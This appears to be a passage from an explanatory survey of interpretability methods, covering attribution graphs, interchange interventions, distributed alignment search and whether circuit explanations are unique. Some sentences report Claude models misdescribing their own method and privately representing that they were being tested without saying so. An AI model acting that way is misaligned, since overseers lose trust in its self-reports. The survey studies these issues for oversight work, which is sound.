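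Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function. They try to limit this risk by training the transcoder on varied text and making it match every layer instead of only the final output.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it produced 95. They could describe the features more precisely than usual because they could check which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated each one.

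The graph contains several parallel paths. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum from the approximate sizes of the two numbers, using features such as those for values around 92. Near the output, the paths combine to select 95, which ends in 5 and is about the right size.

Features like "6 + 9", which the researchers call lookup table features, are necessary for the same reason that a single threshold unit can't compute XOR. A feature applies a threshold to a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect every pair that adds to 5 without also responding to some pairs that don't. The model first needs features for narrower combinations, which later features can bring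 together.

The interventions support the separation between the paths. When the researchers reversed the feature for a final 6, the path for the last digit changed, but the estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Reversing the feature for a final 9 gave 91. The graph predicts which path an intervention will disrupt better than it predicts the resulting number. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in the first answer (9 + 9 = 18) but not the 1 in the second (6 + 6 = 12).

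*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper from the same team, reports that when the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the method taught in school (add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens). According to the paper, the model learned to describe addition from people's written explanations but separately learned to do addition by being trained to predict the answers. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of its mechanism, even when the method it describes would give the right answer.

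As with Clock and Pizza, other researchers have described the same behavior differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the representations of numbers in language models and found components with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which they interpreted as a version of Clock. Ameisen and colleagues consider their own features broadly consistent with this, since a path for the last digit calculates modulo 10. But some important features, such as one for numbers starting with 9, have no simple description in terms of repeating waves.

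Addition is also an unusually favorable case because the researchers could check all the sums. Before doing so, they had mislabeled a "6 + 9" feature as one for any sum ending in 5, based on what followed it in ordinary text. They expect such mistakes to be more common for features related to something like refusing a request, where nobody can list every relevant input.

### What the graphs leave out

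Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further. In an example graph for the 18-layer model, 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through known features, and the rest came from error terms. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph didn't show how the model had recognized the request.

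Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they also don't explain why a head attends to a particular word. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the next word, but not that a head attended to that earlier word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that come after "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns by interactions between features.

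By default, the graphs also show only active features, so they don't show when one feature has kept another off, which is sometimes the important fact. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To find the suppressed features, the researchers had to compare prompts about a known name, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin.

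The companion paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing* concludes that the method is therefore suitable for exploration but not for analyzing prompts in bulk. Even the successful cases explain only part of the computation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making these graphs, also describes them as a partial view of a model's steps.

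One response is to go back to studying the model's own neurons, which removes the risk that a replacement uses a different mechanism. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes the working hypothesis that neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had come to believe. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weights language model. Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent, so most of the computation depended on the strongest 7.8 percent.

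They also had AI agents write short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Another model used these descriptions to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but this was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which restored 73 percent of the performance that could be recovered after ablating the neuron. This is better evidence that the descriptions capture what these neurons contribute to the rest of the model, though a full circuit description would also have to explain how the neurons work together.

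### From complete mechanisms to readable summaries

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such an account has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on safety research likely to be useful within about 18 months. The team made this change partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. It also increasingly investigates why models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

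Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such method. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and the second learns to reconstruct the vector from that description alone:

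activation → text → reconstructed activation

Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. The researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods.

That confirmation is important because the training rewards a description for helping the second copy reconstruct the vector, not directly for being true. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that descriptions can contain false claims and that the results depend on the layer.

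A perfectly accurate description does not show whether the model uses the information. For the input (0, 1), one could reconstruct the hidden layer of both C and D from the text "x2 is on and x1 is off", but only D's output depends on the unit that detects this condition.

Researchers can test whether the model uses the described information by editing the description, converting it back into an activation and putting that into the model. Anthropic's researchers changed models' outputs this way in specific examples. This is causal evidence that the edited activation affects the output, but the edit may also change other information, and the test doesn't identify which later components respond to the activation.

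## Testing a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions

Patching an activation can show that it affects the output, but not that it has the role a particular explanation gives it. Researchers test for that role with an *interchange intervention*. They write down the algorithm they think the network follows, patch the activation, make the matching change in the algorithm, and check whether the network's output agrees with the one the algorithm predicts.

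Geiger and colleagues laid out the procedure in the 2021 paper that introduced the three-digit adding network:

1. Write the algorithm as a series of variables, each computed from earlier ones.
2. Choose an *alignment map*, the rule that says which part of the activations stands for which variable.
3. Run the algorithm and the network on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. In the base run of each, replace the chosen variable, or the activations that stand for it, with the value from the source run. Then compare the outputs.

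In an example from the Stanford AI Lab post, the proposed algorithm adds the first two inputs to get S, then adds the third. For the base input (1, 3, 5), S is 4 and the output is 9. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. If we put the source's S into the base run, the algorithm gives 9 + 5 = 14. If a hidden unit stands for S, copying its activation from the source run into the base run should make the network output 14 too.

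The earlier adding network fails this test because swapping a single unit never changes the output to the required 14. Swapping the unit that holds i + j leaves the output at 9, because the output unit does not use that value. Swapping the unit that holds the full sum changes the output to 15.

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network, under a given alignment map, if matching interventions always have matching results. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write this as

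τ(N with activations set to i, run on x) = H with variables set to τ(i), run on τ(x)

where N is the network, H is the algorithm and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Large networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps on which the outputs agree. For one variable and n possible inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ [N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

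The sum covers every base b and source s. N(b, s) and H(b, s) are the outputs after the swap, and the bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not.

### All sixteen swaps for XOR

Take the algorithm "compute OR, then combine it with NAND using AND", and map its OR variable to the first hidden unit. After a swap, the algorithm's output is OR(source) AND NAND(base). There are four possible bases and four possible sources, which makes 16 swaps. In this table, the first number in each cell is the algorithm's output and the second is network B's:

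| Base | Source 0, 0 | Source 0, 1 | Source 1, 0 | Source 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

Network A matches the algorithm on all 16 swaps, because its first hidden unit computes OR and its output unit combines that with NAND. Network B matches on only 10.

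B fails, for example, when the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1). In the algorithm, OR is 0 for the base and 1 for the source. Putting the 1 into the base run gives 1 AND 1, so the output changes from 0 to 1. B's first hidden unit is "x1 and not x2", which is 0 for both inputs, so the swap has no effect and B's output stays at 0.

The hypothesis would still fail if we chose a different part of B's hidden layer. B has the same hidden activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its output after any swap must be the same for both, but the algorithm's outputs often differ. As a result, no alignment map can match more than 11 of the 16 swaps.

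The swaps also distinguish C from D. With OR mapped to the OR unit, C matches the algorithm on all 16 swaps and D on 11. The swaps never change D's output, so D matches on the 11 that don't change the algorithm's output either. An IIA therefore means little without a baseline, just like a probe's accuracy, since a unit with no effect can score 69 percent, higher than the 62.5 percent for B's first unit.

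### Learning a direction instead of choosing units

These tests assume that each variable has its own units. Geiger and colleagues give a small example where this fails. Their network computes AND, but its hidden layer first rotates the two input bits by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The output is true if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1). Suppose we map the first input bit to h1 and swap its value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The algorithm now has two true bits and outputs true. In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94, so their sum is 1.54 and the output is false. But if we rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before the swap, its coordinates are the two input bits, and every swap gives the right result.

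*Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS) learns such a rotation. It multiplies the base and source activations by a rotation matrix R, replaces some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, and rotates the result back:

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D) R h_base + D R h_source]

I is the identity matrix, and D (unrelated to network D) selects the coordinates to swap. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed.

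Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that receives four objects and reports whether the first two and the last two have the same relation, either both equal or both unequal. The natural algorithm computes each equality and then compares them. DAS found an alignment with this algorithm that had an IIA of 100 percent in the first hidden layer, while a search over groups of whole units reached only 60 percent. For a rival algorithm that only stores the first object, IIA stayed near the chance level of 50 percent. DAS also found no representation of an object's identity within the representation of the first equality, so the network seems to have computed the equality itself by that point.

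The same check changed the conclusion of a second experiment, in which BERT judged pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect alignment with a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But most of that subspace's effect came from separate representations of the two words, which had an IIA of 97 to 98 percent. Swapping the representations of both words also swaps the relation between them, so the perfect score didn't show that BERT had already computed the relation at that layer.

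### How Alpaca checks a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told it to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85 percent of the time. The researchers used a version called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, and compared four algorithms that all solve the task:

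| Proposed algorithm | Highest IIA | Approximate baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, then the upper limit in the final step | 90% | 50% |
| Check each limit separately, then combine the results | 86% | 50% |
| Find the midpoint of the range and compare distances from it | 70% | 60% |
| Store the range as one value and compare the price with it | 72% | 60% |

The first two algorithms fit much better than the others. They are compatible because the first describes only part of what the second does. An IIA can exceed the model's accuracy, as it does here, because a swap sometimes corrects an error.

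At one location where the second algorithm scored 83 percent, replacing the learned rotation with a random one reduced the IIA to 53 percent. The alignment also worked in new settings. The researchers trained the first algorithm's alignment on one price range, tested it on another, and got 95 percent. The second algorithm still scored 83 percent when they added irrelevant text to the prompt, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". These results are good evidence that Alpaca represents the results of the price checks in a form that later steps use. They don't show how Alpaca compares two numbers, a step that all four algorithms leave out.

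### The dispute over misleading subspaces

A method that can choose any direction may find one that changes the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how two directions can combine to do this. The activation along the first, *disconnected* direction varies with the input but doesn't affect later computation. The activation along the second, *dormant* direction could change the output but hardly varies in normal operation. Swapping activations along the sum of the two directions turns variation in the first into a change along the second, which then affects the output.

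Their example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first is disconnected because its output weight is 0, and the second is dormant because its value is always 0. If we swap the hidden layer's component along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1, the hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the third unit, although we left that unit unchanged.

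Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the task about John and Mary. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They did this once in the eighth layer's ordinary units, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference. A 100 percent reduction means the model no longer prefers the right name on average.

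| What the researchers swapped | Ordinary units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the ordinary units, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the model doesn't read. Such parts are easy to find because the layer's 3,072 units write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the layer's activity have no effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that the name mover heads don't read made little difference, so Makelov and colleagues treat that direction as a success for DAS.

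#### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by several of the researchers behind DAS, rejects the word "illusion". It argues that an algorithm is a good explanation to the extent that interventions based on it let us predict and control what the network does, and that finding a direction that passes this test is a discovery about a distributed representation.

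They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The direction in the ordinary units had an IIA of only 4.2 percent, compared with about 70 percent in the residual stream, and they count this as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction while the model's behavior barely changes. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5 percent and a swap lowers this to 50.25 percent, the logit difference has fallen by about half. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that a single component that consistently removes half the logit difference is important, because a few of them together would change the answer.

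In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed the facts a model gave, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to produce one known answer, so it supports only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer". This seems right. By contrast, the experiment with names tested the direction on new names, places and sentence templates.

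Their most general objection is that the test for illusions can reject correct explanations. In the copying network, they remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, and only 20 percent of its effect remains. They get this figure because they leave the remaining vector at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the full effect returns. However, the XOR networks show that the objection is sound.

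#### A perfect score for the wrong network

List D's hidden units in the order OR, NAND, "x1 and not x2", "x2 and not x1", and consider the direction

v = (½, −½, ½, ½)

D's activations have a component of −½ along v for the input (0, 0) and ½ for the other three inputs, so v encodes OR. Swapping along v changes the sum at D's output unit by OR(source) − OR(base). For the base (0, 0) and source (0, 1), all four hidden activations become ½, the output unit's sum is 1, and D outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. D now matches "OR, then AND with NAND" on all 16 swaps.

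DAS could therefore give D a perfect score for an algorithm that describes C. The swap has to get the value of OR from the OR and NAND units, which D never uses, and it then changes the output through the other two units.

Removing the disconnected part of v lowers D's score from 16 to 11, but this drop does not establish a successful detection, because the same thing happens in C when we start from its OR unit, which is the correct location. C's output unit reads only the sum of OR and NAND, so the part of the OR direction that it reads carries both variables. Swapping along that part makes C output the source's answer, which also scores 11.

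We can distinguish C from D by ignoring every unit with an outgoing weight of zero and searching again. C still scores 16, while D can't score above 11 because its remaining units are the same as B's. But trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone who wants to control D can rely on v, since it works for every pair of inputs, but v is misleading for someone who wants to know how D computes XOR. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in their copying network the distinction depends on treating individual units as special, because rotating the hidden layer can make the misleading direction the natural one. They argue that this is less of a problem in a transformer, where the rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

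### Swaps that leave the natural range

Swapping along v gives D's threshold units activations of ½, which they can never produce themselves. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how common such unnatural states are in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the edge of the disc, gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at about 1.41r from the center. The researchers prove that enough swaps of single coordinates will leave almost any natural region, unless it is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

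They also measured the problem in practice and found that three common methods, including Boundless DAS, produced activations that differed more from natural ones than natural samples differed from each other. This difference alone doesn't invalidate a result. In network A, one of the 16 swaps turns both hidden units off, a state that no input produces, and A still gives the output the algorithm predicts.

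Grant and colleagues call a departure *harmless* if it changes nothing that the explanation is about, for example because later weights cancel it. They call it *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, or changes behavior in a way the test doesn't examine. Whether a swap is harmless or pernicious can depend on the claim being tested. The swap along v is harmless to the claim that v can control D's output, but not to the claim that D normally computes XOR from OR.

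One remedy adds a term to the training objective that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones. In the Alpaca experiment, this reduced the departures without lowering accuracy, which is some evidence that the original result didn't depend on them. A modified version also made swaps more accurate on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. Grant and colleagues present the approach as a first step, partly because it reduces all departures instead of identifying the pernicious ones.

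To test whether a method can detect interventions that activate normally unused pathways, researchers need cases with known answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates these by adding pathways to real models. The added pathways have no effect when the model runs normally on the benchmark's prompts, so the original computation remains intact, but an intervention can activate them. The paper then scores detection methods by whether they correctly identify which interventions do so. The automatic distance check in *reward-lens* is one attempt to address this concern in everyday use.

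### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS allows only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

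- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer has different activations for different inputs.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof assumes that every input has its own activation vector. A powerful enough map can then recognize the input and compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination of values back into activations, and it can choose any vector that makes the rest of the network produce the predicted output. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, while the network only turns the chosen vector into the answer.

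This result doesn't apply to Network B because (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same hidden activations, which violates the second assumption. It probably applies to language models, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different activations.

Sutter and colleagues call the consequence a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way, but if they allow every map, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect score.

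#### Experiments on untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one can learn such maps in practice. They compared three kinds: maps that pick individual units, rotations as in DAS, and reversible neural networks. On the task of comparing two equalities, rotations worked well in early layers and poorly in the third. With reversible networks, the IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. The choice of map therefore affects whether the variables appear to be available only in early layers or in every layer.

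The reversible networks also reached an IIA above 80 percent on an untrained network with random weights. In an earlier, similar check with rotations, Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small untrained networks. It began to succeed only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. So the more powerful maps add a problem that rotations largely avoid in small networks.

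Sutter and colleagues then turned to the Pythia language models and the task of naming the indirect object. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Using nonlinear maps, they aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also found alignments for the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task.

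The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had near-perfect IIA from the start of training. Simpler nonlinear maps reached that level later, and the IIA for rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy.

However, one of their algorithms, which copied the first object of the equality task to an intermediate variable, reached an IIA of only around 50 percent even with nonlinear maps. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the map was too small to use it. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that every learned map of limited size will fit every algorithm.

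### Ways to limit the alignment map

The debate resembles the one about probes, where a powerful classifier can do the computation that researchers want to attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear, and otherwise balancing the map's complexity against its accuracy. They find it suggestive that the results with rotations followed the Pythia model's progress, but admit they can't formally justify preferring rotations. Rotations also sometimes gave an IIA higher than the model's own accuracy. In network D, even a single linear direction, v, gives a perfect score for the wrong mechanism.

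Testing on new kinds of inputs is a stronger safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the indirect-object task, the nonlinear map had low IIA on the new names. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable.

Wu and colleagues had found something similar in their work on Alpaca. On an untrained model of the same size, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69 percent, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66 percent). The method could just as easily learn to make the untrained model say "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". The untrained model's IIA fell to zero on all their robustness tests, while Alpaca's stayed high.

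A map that works on new examples hasn't just memorized its training examples, but it can still be misleading. The direction in GPT-2's ordinary units kept its effect on new names and templates, and v works for all four inputs to D. To show that v is misleading, we need a case where C and D give different answers, such as when both inputs are 0.6.

Researchers can also fix the alignment map before they see the results. In *interchange intervention training*, which the Stanford AI Lab post describes, they choose which units should stand for each variable, then train the network both to solve the task and to match the algorithm's outputs after swaps. In the adding example, they would train the network to answer 14 after the swap. Because they don't search for a map, they can't find one that matches by accident. If a finished model can't be retrained, researchers must still choose an algorithm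 and then a map. Méloux and colleagues call this order of work "what-then-where", and they tested how many different explanations it can produce for the same small network.

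## Whether one explanation is the only one that fits

Rival explanations of the same behavior can all pass every test. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to explanations, which are identifiable under a set of criteria if only one explanation can satisfy them. They count two explanations as conflicting if both describe the same behavior at the same level of detail but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

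### Two exhaustive searches

To look for conflicts, they trained networks small enough to check almost every candidate. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it in two ways.

The circuit-first search ran every sub-network with all other units and connections removed. If a sub-network always computed XOR correctly, the researchers counted it as a perfect circuit and tried to read each of its units as a logic gate. A reading needs a cutoff that divides the unit's activations into 0s and 1s, and these values must match the output of some gate applied to the units that feed it.

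The algorithm-first search started from logical formulas for XOR. It tested mappings from each formula's intermediate gates to groups of units and kept those with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, for about 45,500 explanations in total. The second tested only two formulas by hand and found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each formula.

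Méloux and colleagues then repeated both searches on many networks trained to compute various logic gates. These are the median numbers of explanations, leaving out networks for which a search found none:

| Units per hidden layer | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The circuit-first numbers are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped circuits that used more than about 70 percent of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, as expected if the network had less spare capacity, but the decline was significant only up to four gates.

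### What the counts are made of

These numbers are partly a result of running circuits in isolation. Suppose we give network C's two idle units output weights of 2. The output unit's sum is then 4 when XOR is 1 and 1 when it is 0, so with a threshold of 1.5 the network still computes XOR. The OR and NAND units alone are a perfect circuit, identical to network A. The other two units alone are also a perfect circuit and compute XOR in the same way as network B. Any three units also form a perfect circuit, as do all four, so 7 of the 16 possible subsets are perfect.

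Each small circuit shows what part of this network can do alone, but the whole network uses both circuits. Interchange interventions on the whole network rule out both explanations. If we map the first variable of each algorithm to its own unit, A's algorithm matches the network on 14 of the 16 swaps and B's on 13.

Reading each unit as a logic gate also inflates the counts. For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. Many of them differ only for combinations of activations that never occur. For example, one second-layer unit receives NAND as its first input and NOR as its second. One reading says the unit computes the OR of these inputs, and another says it copies the first. The two readings differ only when NOR is on and NAND is off, which no pair of input bits can produce.

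Only 6 of the 24 readings remain if we count readings as the same when they give every unit the same values on all four inputs. These six differ in where they put the cutoffs. For example, one unit computes NAND if the cutoff is −0.003 and NOR if it is 0.321. Like the circuit's other hidden units, it has three levels of activation, for inputs with no 1s, one 1 and two 1s. A description that allowed three values per unit would cover all six readings.

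The algorithm-first results for this network similarly reduce to fewer distinct explanations. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings, with 12 mappings in total. All four formulas begin with OR and AND or their negations, as network A does, and none uses B's conditions. They form two pairs that differ only in swapping the roles of 0 and 1. Much of the remaining variety comes from two interchangeable first-layer units. The larger counts may not shrink this much, but they clearly overstate the number of substantially different explanations.

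The small number of possible inputs also contributes to the problem, since a circuit has to give only four correct answers. Adding noise to the inputs during training reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the average number of readings per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400. The algorithm-first counts barely changed. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers alone.

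### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for circuits that differ as much as possible. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could name the indirect object with every other connection set to zero. They penalized each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

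They also found a circuit with three connections that was right 86.7 percent of the time. It runs from the input through the first layer of ordinary units and one attention head to the output. That head is one of the negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, heads that normally lower the score of the name they attend to. With its other inputs removed, it probably attends to all positions about equally and so lowers the repeated name's score the most. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method the full model doesn't use.

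Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy above 99 percent, so Chen and colleagues conclude that none is essential. However, removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31 percent. When the researchers excluded all three from their searches, they found good circuits for each of the task's two sentence patterns, but none that handled both well. These results are strong evidence against a unique circuit, but weaker evidence against a shared core.

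How much circuits overlap also depends on what they must reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair shared 6 percent of their combined connections when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

Different connections can also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again and must continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits worked about as well on other token frequencies as on their own, even though they looked specialized. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99 percent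 of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between the groups also left the computation intact.

This could have meant that the tests could not detect different mechanisms. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components in six of these models, and the tests detected the difference in all six. I therefore think many of the rival circuits in language models are more likely to be different samples of one redundant mechanism than separate algorithms.

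*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. Replacing a group's activations with those from the first-step question usually changed the model's preferred answer to the intermediate one, Simba in this example. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it too.

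Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. This makes sense because a smaller preference takes fewer neurons to overturn. Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small preference after seeing some of the results, so the exact size of the difference is tentative.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that the circuit a search finds depends on the search procedure as well as the model, and notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain the circuit is. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

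### Whether a unique explanation is necessary

One reply is that people can accept several explanations if each helps to predict or control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether a network has one true decomposition and describes *explanatory pluralism*, the view that different explanatory aims often require different models.

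Pluralism works well for explanations at different levels, such as the two descriptions of modular addition. It helps less with the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues looked for, because they held the purpose and level of detail fixed. Rival explanations may also disagree on new inputs. Networks A and B match on all pairs of bits, but they disagree when both inputs are 0.6, as C and D do. Someone who chose the wrong explanation would then make a wrong prediction.

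Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out either, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a very different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, with a causal justification for any part it leaves out. In the modified network C, this requirement would rule out both two-unit circuits, because switching on an excluded unit for the input (0, 0) changes the answer.

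Vilas and colleagues propose a framework with explanations at several levels, each confirmed by different kinds of tests. Several criteria together rule out more rival explanations than any one alone, but more than one explanation may still fit.

### Networks with a known answer

In a trained language model, researchers can't check whether their chosen explanation is the right one. Compiled networks, like those Lžičař used, avoid this problem because their weights come from a known program. The programmer usually writes it in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations act on each position separately, like a layer of ordinary units. Others imitate attention by selecting positions and averaging their values. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, a position that selects the first two receives 15. A compiler called Tracr then turns the program into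 transformer weights.

These weights are unlike those of a trained model. Attention is all or nothing, each variable has its own direction, and the network has no components unrelated to the program. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes InterpBench, a collection of more realistic networks. Its creators train a new transformer to respond to swaps as the compiled one does, and penalize contributions from components outside the intended circuit. The new weights and activations resemble those of ordinary models, but the circuit is still known.

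Researchers can then count the connections that a search misses or wrongly includes. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) contains a model of this kind for the indirect-object task. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on known circuits and used it to find circuits in 16 new cases. The network's median AUROC for telling circuit connections from others was 0.946.

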